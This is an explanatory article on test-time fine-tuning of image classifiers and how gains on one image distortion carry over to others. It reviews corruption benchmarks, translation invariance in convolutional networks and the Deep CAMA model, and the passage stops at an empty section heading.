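# Test-time fine-tuning on manipulated data and its transfer to unseen distribution shifts

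## Distribution shift, test-time adaptation and how transfer is measured

Test-time fine-tuning trains an already trained neural network for a few more steps while it is in use, on newly arrived data that usually have no labels. It is meant to correct a common failure, in which a network that classifies clean images almost perfectly can make many mistakes when the images are noisy, blurred or off centre. Researchers have studied it since about 2020 on deliberately altered images, including the shifted digits used to test deep CAMA, a classifier that models the manipulation separately from the digit's identity. Its value depends on how much accuracy the network regains on the alteration it has adapted to, and on how much of that gain carries over to alterations that were not in its data.

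### Classifiers and shifted inputs

An image classifier is a function that takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. A large set of numbers, called weights, determines which label it returns. Training changes the weights step by step so that the classifier's labels match the correct ones more often on a training set. Accuracy is the share of correct labels on test images not used in training.

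That figure predicts later performance only if the later images resemble the training images. When they do not, there is a distribution shift. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) defines this as q(x, y) ≠ p(x, y), where p is the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y in training and q is their joint distribution in use.

Different situations satisfy this condition. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical classifier that is trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients and then used in a region where the disease is common, so the mix of labels has shifted. In another of its examples, a driving system trained in clear weather has to work in fog or snow, but the classes stay the same. The driving case is a covariate shift, in which the inputs change, q(x) ≠ p(x), but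 the link from input to label does not, q(y | x) = p(y | x). Most research on adapting models at test time concerns covariate shift.

A manipulation deliberately produces a covariate shift by changing the input without changing its correct label. Moving a handwritten 7 a few pixels to the right leaves it a 7 but changes most of the pixel values along its strokes. If every training digit sat near the centre, nothing in training discouraged weights that work only there. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position, which should help but does not guarantee that they handle the move. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, applied 15 manipulations to MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, and checked by eye that people could still read the results. Their convolutional network scored 99.22% on clean digits, 98.26% on digits with shot noise (speckling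 that mimics the random arrival of light), and 56.33% on translated, or shifted, digits.

Much larger networks have a milder form of the same weakness. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) shifted the crop of a photograph by one pixel and tested two models pretrained on very large image collections, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. For about 40% of test images, some one-pixel shift changed which other image of the same class was nearest in the model's internal representation. The predicted class changed less often. The worst one-pixel shift changed it for about 7% of images with DINOv2 and about 15% with OpenCLIP.

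### Three remedies

Training-set augmentation happens before deployment. Developers add altered copies of the training images, whose labels they already know, and the model stays fixed after training. This requires no data from deployment, but developers need a good guess about how the images there will differ from the training images.

Fine-tuning with labels takes place after the shift has appeared, when someone collects a small set of shifted images, labels them and continues training. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models on sets such as 1,000 labelled images with one corruption, then tested them on other images with the same corruption. Labels make this method effective. Fine-tuning on translated digits raised the accuracy of Mu and Gilmer's digit network on that manipulation from 56.33% to 99.07%.

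Test-time adaptation also acts after the shift has appeared, but it uses only the unlabelled images that the model has to classify anyway. Some methods merely recompute the averages and spreads by which the network rescales its internal signals. Test-time fine-tuning goes further and changes weights by gradient steps:

θ′ = θ − α ∇L(x; θ)

Here θ stands for the current weights, x for a batch of unlabelled images, α for the step size and L for a loss that needs no labels. Tent, for example, uses the entropy of the predictions as its loss, so each step makes the model more confident but doesn't guarantee that its predictions are correct.

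How much adaptation helps without labels depends on the manipulation. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (2021) reports that average accuracy on MNIST-C, excluding translation, rose from 87.7% before adaptation to as much as 99.1% after it. On translated digits, the same kind of network started at 64.6%. Its accuracy was 64.4% after recomputing statistics and 78.7% with the best method. Translated digits are therefore hard for label-free methods, although fine-tuning with labels almost solves them.

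Test-time methods also differ in whether they reset, meaning they return to the source model (the network before any test-time change) before new data arrive. Lee and colleagues ran one unsupervised method with and without resets on corrupted ImageNet photographs, updating all weights on one image at a time. The source model's accuracy was 46.5%. Adaptation gave 47.8% with a reset after every image and 1.8% without resets. Both runs used the same loss, so a result for the method is hard to interpret unless the reset rule is reported.

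### The corruption benchmarks

Most of the larger studies use a family of datasets that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced. Their ImageNet-C consists of altered copies of the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. It has 15 corruption types in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise
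- blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic transform, pixelate and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 types comes at five severities, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong), for a total of 75 conditions. CIFAR-10-C applies the same scheme to the 10,000 small test images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and CIFAR-100-C applies it to the test images of CIFAR-100, which has 100. None of the 15 types moves the whole object across the frame, as translation does in MNIST-C. The closest is the elastic transform, which stretches or contracts small regions. Results on these benchmarks therefore provide little direct evidence about performance on translated digits.

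Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the 15 test corruptions because they wanted to measure robustness to corruptions the network had not seen. For tuning, they supplied four extra types, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturate. Test-time adaptation openly departs from this guidance, since the model adapts to the test corruption itself, though without labels.

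Papers commonly report only severity 5, as *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) does for all three datasets. This choice affects the size of the reported gains, since adaptation has the most errors to correct at severity 5. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, ran all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. At severity 1, their source model averaged 86.90% accuracy, and Tent raised that by 3.97 points. At severity 5, the source model averaged 56.49%, and Tent raised that by 24.93 points.

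### Same-shift gain and transfer gain

Write acc(B) for the source model's accuracy on shift B, and acc(B | A) for its accuracy on B after it has adapted on A only. Two differences then answer the two questions about test-time fine-tuning:

same-shift gain = acc(A | A) − acc(A)

transfer gain = acc(B | A) − acc(B)

Suppose a source model scores 50% on both shift A and shift B. After adapting on A, it scores 80% on A and 52% on B. The same-shift gain is 80 − 50 = 30 points, but the transfer gain is only 52 − 50 = 2 points.

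The baseline in both formulas is the source model on the same shift, and other baselines are misleading. Adaptation slightly improved accuracy on B, but comparing 52% on B with 80% on A suggests a loss of 28 points. Comparing two adaptation methods on B shows which is better, but both may be worse than the source model.

The literature also uses "transfer" for other quantities. In *Adaptive Cascading Network for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, Nguyen, Qiao and Peng (2024) define forward transfer for a model that adapts to a sequence of shifts. It is the model's accuracy on a shift after adapting on all earlier shifts and then on that one, minus its accuracy after adapting on that one alone. Suppose adapting on B alone gives 80% accuracy on B, and adapting on A and then B gives 82%. Forward transfer is then 2 points, but the transfer gain could still be zero or negative, because in both runs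 the model adapts on B before it is tested.

Accuracy on B can rise, stay the same or fall. In the invented example, 52% is weak positive transfer, 50% would be no transfer and no damage, and 45% would be harm. A claim that a method "generalises" to a new shift can mean that accuracy rose or only that it did not change, and an average over several corruptions can hide a fall. *Family Matters* (Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured transfer directly. They adapted a vision transformer on ten corruption types from CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, stopped all updates and tested it on the other five. The table gives the change in accuracy against the source model, in percentage points, for Tent and two methods designed to be more stable, SAR and CoTTA.

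| Held-out corruption | Tent | SAR | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | +0.2 | 0.0 | −15.1 |
| Contrast | +15.6 | +0.5 | −33.8 |
| Elastic transform | +1.5 | +0.1 | −28.5 |
| Pixelate | −3.0 | −0.1 | −10.6 |
| JPEG compression | +0.7 | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mean | +3.0 | +0.1 | −21.8 |

All three outcomes appear in the bottom row. Tent's mean gain of 3.0 points comes entirely from the contrast corruption, where the source model was wrong on almost half the images. Its average change over the other four corruptions is slightly negative. CoTTA does not always collapse, since it gained 1.2 points in the same test on ImageNet-C.

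### What to ask of an experiment

The two formulas are simple, but experiments fill them in under different conditions. Four questions decide what a reported gain means.

- Were the scored images also the adaptation images? Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, let a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, recompute its statistics on all 50,000 images of a condition and then scored it on those images. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. That is a fair test where images arrive in bulk, and no labels leak, but it leaves open how the adapted model would do on further images with the same corruption. Transfer tests have their own version of the problem. CIFAR-10-C applies every corruption to the same 10,000 pictures, so a model that adapts on all the noisy copies and then classifies the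 foggy copies has already processed each picture once. A stricter test would use different pictures for A and B.

- Was the model frozen before the test on B? Doloriel and colleagues froze it, and so did *ViDA* (2023), where the model adapted on the first five types of ImageNet-C and then faced the remaining ten directly, with a reported reduction of 9.6% in average error. In an ordinary stream of corruptions the model goes on updating when B arrives, and its score on B mixes what carried over from A with what it has just picked up from B. Freezing the weights may not be enough. A network that recomputes its normalisation statistics from each batch of B is still adapting to B.

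- Did anyone check accuracy on clean images? *Uniformity First* (2025) gives the practical reason: in use, nobody knows in advance whether an image will be corrupted. Its tests therefore run from severity 0, meaning clean, to severity 5. Mild shifts already show the danger. In the study by Guha Majumdar and Saha, each of three methods lowered accuracy on 6 or 7 of the 75 conditions, mostly weak changes of brightness, fog, contrast or focus on which the source model was already right at least 90% of the time. Every condition began from a fresh source model, so no earlier corruption can explain the loss. For a model that has adapted on A, clean images are simply one more B, and the transfer gain on them can be negative.

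- How closely are A and B related? Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on 512 combinations of nine simple image transforms and measured how near each combination came to each test corruption, using the features of a trained network as the yardstick. For 12 of the 15 types in CIFAR-10-C, closeness and error went together, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Overlaid copies of a shifted image look much like motion blur, for instance, and training on them helped with motion blur although the training set contained none. The correlation stayed strong when they left the weights alone and only adapted the normalisation statistics to the transformed images, so the point is not confined to augmentation. Leaving the exact test corruption out of the data is therefore a weak guarantee that it is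 new. In *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026), the main tables use a separate adapter for each held-out corruption, and the one scored on Gaussian noise could still learn from shot noise and impulse noise. A further test there uses a single adapter trained on all 15 types and scores it on the extra types, such as speckle noise and Gaussian blur, which also have near relatives among the 15. The split that Doloriel and colleagues chose is harder, because it holds out the whole digital group together with brightness.

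## Training on one distortion and testing on another

Ordinary supervised training provides a baseline for test-time methods. Researchers train a network on many correctly labelled images with distortion A and measure its accuracy on distortion B. If this training barely improves accuracy on B, a few gradient steps without labels are unlikely to improve it more. The comparison is imperfect because long training also changes the weights more and can make the network more specialized to A.

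### One network for each distortion

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues first compared people with three standard networks trained on clean ImageNet photographs. They grouped part of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, because people naturally call a German shepherd a dog. Viewers saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The experiment covered twelve kinds of alteration and 82,880 trials. People and networks did about equally well on greyscale images and images with reversed colours. People were more accurate on all the other alterations, and the networks' errors became concentrated in a few categories as the images got worse. ResNet-152, for example, labelled almost every image with strong noise as a bottle.

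To see whether training could close this gap, Geirhos and colleagues trained a series of ResNet-50 networks from random weights on the 16 categories. Each of the first nine networks saw only one kind of image:

- ordinary colour
- greyscale
- reduced contrast
- low-pass filtered, which means blurred
- high-pass filtered, which keeps only fine detail
- phase noise, which scrambles how an image's frequency components line up
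- rotation by multiples of 90 degrees
- uniform noise, which adds a random value between −w and w to every pixel
- salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white

Each specialist was trained on its own distortion at every strength used in the test, with the strength drawn at random for each training image.

The networks trained on one distortion beat the human viewers by a large margin on that distortion (there were no human data for salt-and-pepper noise). Very little of this advantage carried over to other distortions. Compared with the network trained on ordinary colour images, they were slightly more accurate on a few of these and less accurate on some. The most striking failure was between salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise, which look much alike to a person. A network trained on either one scored close to chance (1/16, or 6.25%) on the other.

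In a second series, each network was trained on two distortions, with uniform noise on half of the images and one other distortion on the other half. These networks did better than those trained on a single distortion, including on a few distortions that were not in their training data. But they had also trained for 200 passes through the data instead of 100. A network trained on uniform noise alone improved with the longer schedule too, so the extra training time may account for most of the difference.

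The last two networks each trained on eight of the nine kinds of image, one without uniform noise and the other without salt-and-pepper noise. Both reached high accuracy on all eight, so a single ResNet-50 has enough capacity for many distortions at once. On the noise they had not seen, they scored only 11 to 14%, while a specialist scored above 70%. They were about 5 to 8 points above chance, compared with more than 60 for the specialist, even though their training included a similar-looking noise.

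### Noise and blur

We can calculate both gains directly from an earlier fine-tuning experiment. In *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2017) started with VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, and tuned it on clean images from each of four smaller datasets. They fine-tuned one copy of this source model on images with Gaussian noise and another on images with Gaussian blur, keeping half of every batch clean. They tested each copy at ten strengths of each distortion.

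Their score is the area under the curve of accuracy against strength, scaled so that 1.00 means every image is classified correctly at every strength. The table gives the change in that score relative to the source model.

| Dataset | Tuned on noise, tested on noise | Tuned on noise, tested on blur | Tuned on blur, tested on blur | Tuned on blur, tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | +0.21 | +0.05 | +0.36 | 0.00 |
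| Caltech256 | +0.20 | −0.01 | +0.20 | +0.03 |
| Scene67 | +0.29 | +0.03 | +0.21 | +0.02 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | +0.25 | +0.02 | +0.39 | −0.03 |

Tuning on one distortion raised scores on that distortion by 0.20 to 0.39 and changed scores on the other by −0.03 to 0.05. Noise and blur are a hard pair because noise adds fine detail to an image and blur removes it, but a single network can learn both. On the 50 ImageNet classes, a copy tuned on a mixture of the two scored 0.77 on noise, the same as a copy tuned only on noise, and 0.63 on blur, compared with 0.67 for a copy tuned only on blur.

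Dodge and Karam also looked at where in the network the adjustment happens. They combined the clean, noise and blur networks into one system, with a small extra network that weights each one for a given image. With separate early layers and shared later ones, the system scored 0.77 on Caltech101 using about 40% of the full parameter count. A system of similar size with shared early layers and separate final layers scored 0.60. The useful changes were therefore mostly in the early layers, which respond to edges and texture. This may be one reason so little transfers, since filters adapted to speckle have no obvious use on an image without fine detail.

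The same two researchers came to a different conclusion from Geirhos and colleagues about how networks compare with people. In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), they fine-tuned three networks on noisy or blurred pictures of ten dog breeds. Fine-tuning helped, but the networks still did much worse than human viewers, even on the distortion they had trained on. However, the networks had only 250 training images, and the viewers could take their time, spending a median of six seconds on each clean image in a practice round. Geirhos and colleagues trained their networks on about a fifth of the ImageNet training set and showed people each image for a fifth of a second, so "above human" in their study means better than a person who has had one brief glance.

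### Gaussian noise that helps with other corruptions

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, obtained much more transfer from a single distortion. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with labels, adding Gaussian noise to half of each batch. They tuned the standard deviation of the noise, σ, and found that about 0.5 worked best for pixel values between 0 and 1. This is stronger than the Gaussian noise at any severity in ImageNet-C (0.08 to 0.38).

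Average accuracy over all 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. On the 12 types that are not noise, it rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, a mean transfer gain of 4.8 points. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed (76.1% before, 75.9% after). Rusak and colleagues compared values of σ on ImageNet-C itself, so the 4.8-point gain is probably a little optimistic for a corruption that nobody has measured in advance.

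The gain varied widely between corruptions. Accuracy rose from 27% to 38% on glass blur, from 45% to 55% on pixelated images, from 53% to 62% on JPEG compression and from 39% to 47% on defocus blur. It stayed at 68% on brightness and 39% on contrast, and fell from 46% to 44% on fog. Most of the corruptions on which accuracy rose alter fine detail, as noise does. Fog and low contrast, where training on noise did not help, mainly wash out the whole image.

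To explain why earlier experiments showed so little transfer, Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise. The strongest uniform noise in the 2018 study had w = 0.9, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.9/√3 ≈ 0.52 before clipping. Because the study first reduced the images to 30% of their contrast, this noise was about three and a half times as strong, relative to the picture underneath, as noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on full-contrast images. Geirhos and colleagues also trained from random weights, and Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they tried that instead of fine-tuning.

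The contrast with Dodge and Karam is harder to explain, since they too fine-tuned a pretrained network and kept half of each batch clean. One difference is that they drew the noise strength at random for each image. Rusak and colleagues tried a version of this, drawing σ from the five levels in ImageNet-C to match the test noise more closely. Compared with the fixed σ, accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 58% to 67%, but accuracy on the 12 other types fell from 47.1% to 45.2%. Dodge and Karam also had far fewer training images, only 25 per class on two of their datasets, and neither study separates the effects of these two differences.

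In Adversarial Noise Training, Rusak and colleagues then trained a second network to generate the noise that caused the most classification errors, and trained the classifier on that noise. When they let the noise form small patches instead of independent pixels, accuracy on snow reached 39%, compared with 33% for the source model and 35% after training on Gaussian noise. The patches look somewhat like snowflakes, so the extra gain may depend on how closely the training noise resembles the test corruption.

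### How similar the two distortions are

Mintun and colleagues gave resemblance an exact definition. Let g(x) be the activations in the last hidden layer of a trained network for image x. They represent a transform t by the average change it causes in those activations:

f(t) = mean over x of [g(t(x)) − g(x)]

The distance between a training scheme and a test corruption is then

d = min over a of ‖f(a) − mean over c of f(c)‖

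where a runs over sampled transforms from the training scheme and c over samples of the corruption. The formula takes the nearest training sample instead of the average one because a few close examples can be enough. To show this, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur. Error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture had fallen almost to zero.

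If resemblance explains the gains on ImageNet-C, those gains should shrink on corruptions that do not resemble it. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to ImageNet-C. They set the strengths so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error rate on the new set (57.7%) as on ImageNet-C (58.1%). The table shows how much six training methods reduced the error on each set, in percentage points.

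| Training method | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on the dissimilar set |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (automatically chosen image edits) | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (photographs repainted in other styles) | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix (blends of simple edits) | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial Noise Training | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

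Every method lost part of its advantage. Patch Gaussian lost most of it, and the broader mixtures of edits kept more. The outcome also depended heavily on the pair of training and test distortions. The Adversarial Noise Training model that Rusak and colleagues released reduced error from 68.6% to 35.8% on one unseen kind of noise, but increased it from 49.4% to 56.9% on an unseen checkerboard pattern that covers parts of the image.

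Distortions that look alike to people may not be alike to a network. The networks of Geirhos and colleagues, for example, treated salt-and-pepper and uniform noise as unrelated. The distance measure is also imperfect, since it predicts error poorly for brightness and places the new noise far from impulse noise although the two are similar in concept. It is therefore hard to tell from the names of two corruptions whether training on one will help with the other.

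### Large pretrained models

These experiments mostly used convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. A model with more varied pretraining might have features that help fine-tuning on one distortion transfer to others. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal et al., 2026) tested this with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Google had pretrained it on a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. Despite the word "adversarial" in the title, the training images had ordinary Gaussian blur or noise.

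Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each distortion and strength on 10,000 labelled images, then tested the copies on 1,000 new ones. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. Training on blur made little or no difference to accuracy on noise, and vice versa. Accuracy on clean images also stayed about the same. Dodge and Karam had found the same result for blur and noise nine years earlier, using a different architecture with narrower pretraining.

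The experiment could have missed a transfer gain of two or three percentage points, because with 1,000 test images the standard error of an accuracy near 65% is about 1.5 points. The strongest training noise had a standard deviation of about 0.26, roughly half the value that worked best for Rusak and colleagues. Gao and colleagues did not test pairs of distortions from the same family, such as two kinds of blur, where transfer should be greater, according to the work on similarity.

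After fine-tuning, the correct class also became the leading candidate at an earlier layer of the model. The researchers then compared the model's internal features for each image and its blurred copy, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into many features of which only a few are active at once. The similarity between the two was almost the same before and after fine-tuning, even though the model had become better at classifying blurred images. If fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to recognize the signs of one distortion, there is little reason to expect it to help with another.

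It is hard to find a distortion that models trained on web images have not already seen. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, and easily found pictures with the kinds of noise, blur, weather and compression that ImageNet-C contains. They therefore designed six artificial distortions that should be rare online. One replaces small tiles of the image with other pictures of similar colour, another cuts the image into bent vertical strips, and a third pastes unrelated image patches over it.

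Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 people on 16 broad categories. The best models matched or beat the best human viewers overall, reversing the 2018 result, although people still did better on the strongest vertical-strip distortion. Unfamiliar distortions still caused large drops in accuracy. One very large vision transformer, pretrained on LAION-2B and then tuned on ImageNet, scored 99.8% on clean images, but its accuracy on the six distortions ranged from 24.6% with pasted patches to 88.2% with a checkerboard of light and dark squares.

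Fine-tuning that model on images with the six distortions raised the two figures to 67.4% and 97.8%. The training data included every distortion in the test, so these gains don't measure transfer to unseen distortions. They do show that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify many more of them correctly.

Models can also lose accuracy on corruptions they saw in pretraining. In *Mint*, Bao, Deng and He (2025) studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. As corruption became more severe, CLIP's internal representations of different classes moved closer together and its accuracy fell. Pretraining on web data seems to raise the source model's accuracy on corrupted images. None of these studies tested whether it also increases the transfer gain, since Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model pretrained on ImageNet.

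### Why convolution does not give invariance to position

Moving an object leaves its fine detail intact, so there is no obvious reason why training on noise would help a network recognize the object in a new position. Rusak and colleagues also trained a digit classifier with Gaussian noise and tested it on MNIST-C. Average accuracy rose from 86.9% to 92.4%. Accuracy on foggy digits rose from 50% to 91%, but accuracy on translated digits went from 57% to 56%.

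One dimension is enough to show why using the same filters at every position does not make a network handle translation. A filter with weights w turns the input x into an output h, whose value at position i is

h[i] = Σₖ w[k] x[i + k]

Now move the input s positions to the right, so that x′[i] = x[i − s]. The output becomes

h′[i] = Σₖ w[k] x[i + k − s] = h[i − s]

The output has moved by the same amount as the input, a property called equivariance. A classifier's final answer needs to be invariant, meaning that it stays the same when the input moves.

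In many networks, the next step is to flatten the output, which means listing all its values in one long vector. A fully connected layer then gives each position its own weight. The score for class c is

z_c = Σᵢ v_c[i] h[i]

and after the shift it is

z_c′ = Σᵢ v_c[i] h[i − s] = Σᵢ v_c[i + s] h[i]

if the object stays inside the frame. The two scores are equal for every possible image only if v_c[i + s] = v_c[i], so the weights would have to be the same at both positions.

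Training on centred objects does nothing to make them the same. The gradient for each weight is

∂L/∂v_c[i] = (∂L/∂z_c) h[i]

If h[i] is zero in every training image, the gradient for its weight is also zero, so the weight keeps its random starting value. Suppose a filter for horizontal strokes outputs 1 at position 10 for every 7 in the training set, and training raises the weight for "7" there to 2.0. The filter's output at position 14 was always 0, so the weight there is still −0.1. If the digit moves four positions to the right, the stroke's contribution to the score for "7" drops from 2.0 to −0.1.

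Global average pooling avoids this problem in principle by replacing the flattened vector with the average of h over all positions, which does not depend on where the object is. But most networks also skip positions to save computation. If a layer keeps only h[0], h[2], h[4] and so on, a shift by one position makes it keep a different set of values. The layer follows shifts of two positions exactly, but not shifts of one. Pooling layers that take the largest value in a small window can absorb shifts of a pixel or so, but they usually skip positions too.

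### Learning invariance and losing it again

Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, measured how much this matters in practice. They used five datasets with ten classes each: handwritten digits, Japanese characters, clothing and two sets of three-dimensional objects. They shrank each picture to 50 × 50 pixels and placed it on a black 224 × 224 canvas. They made one version of each dataset with every object at the middle of the left edge and another with objects at random positions across the canvas.

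They trained seven networks on the single position until accuracy reached at least 95%, then tested them at positions across the canvas. The training and test pictures were the same, so any loss of accuracy came from the change of position alone.

Most networks that started from random weights failed once the object had moved a short distance. AlexNet and the standard VGG16 performed at chance on all five datasets. DenseNet-121, in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers, was the only one to reach high accuracy on most of them. Two versions of VGG16 that other researchers had modified to tolerate shifts did only slightly better than the unmodified network. Adding global average pooling to VGG16 raised accuracy across the canvas to 98%, but ResNet-50, which already has it, still failed. ResNet-50's accuracy formed a checkerboard pattern over the canvas, which suggests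 that skipped positions caused the failure.

Networks pretrained on ImageNet did better in every case than those without pretraining. On 26 classes of handwritten letters, VGG16 scored 84% across the canvas with ImageNet pretraining and 5% without it (chance was 3.8%). Biscione and Bowers suspected that the cause was random cropping, a routine step in ImageNet training that shows the network the same objects at different positions. They tested this by replacing ImageNet with simple datasets whose objects appeared all over the canvas. After training on letters at every position and then on digits at a single position, VGG16 recognised the digits across the canvas with 96.8% accuracy.

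Tolerance to shifts can therefore transfer to new objects, but only after suitable training. Biscione and Bowers tried several weaker kinds of training with the letters:

- They divided the canvas into nine areas and showed two letters in each. The network saw objects everywhere, but each letter moved very little. It recognised letters only in their own areas, and its tolerance did not extend to new digits.
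- They showed all letters everywhere except in the upper-right quarter. The network recognised them in that quarter only part of the time.
- They showed the letters T to Z only in the upper-right quarter and A to S only in the rest. When A to S appeared in the upper-right quarter, the network failed.

The network apparently has to see each object class move across the full range before it treats position as irrelevant.

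Further training can also undo a network's ability to recognize objects at any position. Biscione and Bowers took networks that had learned one of the three-dimensional object sets at all positions, with at least 95% accuracy, and retrained them on the same objects at a single position. The networks' average accuracy across the canvas fell to 79.56%. They had learned to ignore areas where nothing appeared during retraining. This is an example of catastrophic interference, in which new training overwrites earlier learning.

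Accuracy alone cannot show whether a network lost its invariance or never had it, so Biscione and Bowers also compared internal representations. Let T be the average similarity between the representations of the same object at two positions, and U the average similarity between different objects. Their measure is

I = (T − U) / (1 − U)

A value of 1 means that moving the object leaves its representation unchanged, and 0 means that moving it changes the representation as much as replacing it with another object would. Without subtracting U, a network that represents all images the same way would appear perfectly invariant. For networks with random weights, the measure was almost always below 0.2. After training at all positions, it averaged 0.83 on unseen datasets, which shows that the networks had learned a general tolerance to shifts. Further training at a single position reduced this tolerance.

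### What this predicts for horizontal and vertical shifts

For a digit classifier with a flattened layer, these results predict a large gain on the type of shift used in training and a small gain on other shifts. In two dimensions, the layer has a weight v_c[i, j] for each row i and column j. Training on horizontal shifts pushes the weights towards v_c[i, j + s] = v_c[i, j], making them more similar along each row. Tolerance to vertical shifts requires v_c[i + s, j] = v_c[i, j], which can fail even when the horizontal condition holds exactly, because the weights can still differ between rows.

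Some of the gain could still transfer, because the convolutional filters are the same at every position and any improvement in them could help with shifts in both directions. A digit that moves up by one or two pixels also covers mostly the same rows as before. The partial success in the empty quarter of the canvas suggests that some tolerance can spread to nearby positions. Transfer should therefore be weakest for large vertical shifts, which move strokes into rows that were empty throughout training. Even training on horizontal and vertical shifts separately would leave the corners of the image unused, so diagonal shifts could remain difficult.

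The transfer gain could also be negative. If a source model has learned to recognise digits at all positions, fine-tuning it on horizontal shifts alone could erase some of its tolerance to vertical shifts, just as training at a single position did. A source model trained only on centred digits has little such tolerance to lose. Biscione and Bowers did not train on shifts in one direction and test on shifts in the other, but the ordinary networks trained on shifted digits in the deep CAMA experiments allow a direct check.

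## Deep CAMA, a classifier that models the manipulation separately

An ordinary classifier maps pixels directly to a label, so the same weights must handle both a digit's identity and its position. *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) introduces Deep CAMA (deep causal manipulation augmented model), a classifier that handles them separately. It models how a label, a handwriting style and a manipulation together produce an image, and it classifies an image by finding the label that best explains the pixels. Fine-tuning at test time changes only the parts that handle the manipulation.

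### How the model generates an image

Zhang and colleagues sort the causes of an image X into three groups. Y is the label. M covers anything someone could change artificially without changing the label, such as position or rotation. Z covers the remaining causes, such as handwriting style, which they assume nobody can manipulate. A valid manipulation changes M but not Y or Z. The training data include X and Y but not M or Z, which the model has to infer.

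The joint probability of all four is

p(x, y, z, m) = p(m) p(z) p(y) p(x | y, z, m)

The first three factors give the probability of each manipulation, style and label before anyone has seen the image. The last factor is a neural network called the decoder, which generates an image from y, z and m. In the version for digits, z is a list of 64 numbers and m is a list of 32. The decoder has a separate network for each of the three inputs, and a merging network combines their outputs into an image.

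Going backwards from an image to its causes is harder, because an exact answer would require a sum over every possible style and manipulation. A second set of networks approximates it:

q(z, m | x, y) = q(m | x) q(z | x, y, m)

The first factor estimates the manipulation from the image alone, and the second estimates the style from the image, the label and the manipulation. Because q(m | x) does not use the label, it also works on unlabelled test images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the label is a simplification. An image that looks like an upright 6 has not been rotated if its label is 6, but has been turned upside down if its label is 9. The label therefore carries information about the manipulation that q(m | x) ignores.

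### Training

Training should make the observed images and labels probable under the model. The exact log-probability is out of reach for the same reason as before, so Zhang and colleagues maximise an evidence lower bound, or ELBO, which is never larger than the exact value. For clean images they set m to zero:

ELBO(x, y, do(m = 0)) = E[log p(x | y, z, m = 0) + log p(y) + log p(z) − log q(z | x, y, m = 0)]

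E is the average over styles z drawn from q(z | x, y, m = 0). The first term is high when the decoder's output matches the image. The two terms in z together penalise the model for relying on styles that are improbable under p(z). The notation do(m = 0), from causal inference, means that someone set m to zero rather than observing it to be zero.

The manipulation networks learn almost nothing from clean images. The network for q(m | x) does not appear in the formula. The decoder's M network does, but its input is always zero, so the weights in its first layer get no gradient. Its later layers learn only to produce one fixed output for clean images. A deep CAMA model trained on clean digits therefore has to learn everything about shifts during fine-tuning.

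If manipulated images are available during training, the model can infer m for them. The bound then averages over both z and m:

ELBO(x, y) = E[log p(x, y, z, m) − log q(z, m | x, y)]

The training objective combines clean data D with manipulated data D′, using a weight λ between 0 and 1:

λ · mean over D of ELBO(x, y, do(m = 0)) + (1 − λ) · mean over D′ of ELBO(x, y)

Developers need to know which images are clean, but not how the others were manipulated. Zhang and colleagues trained a model this way on clean and shifted digits, then had it redraw shifted digits with m set to zero. The redrawn digits kept their identity and moved to the centre, so M contained most of the information about position.

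### Classification by Bayes' rule

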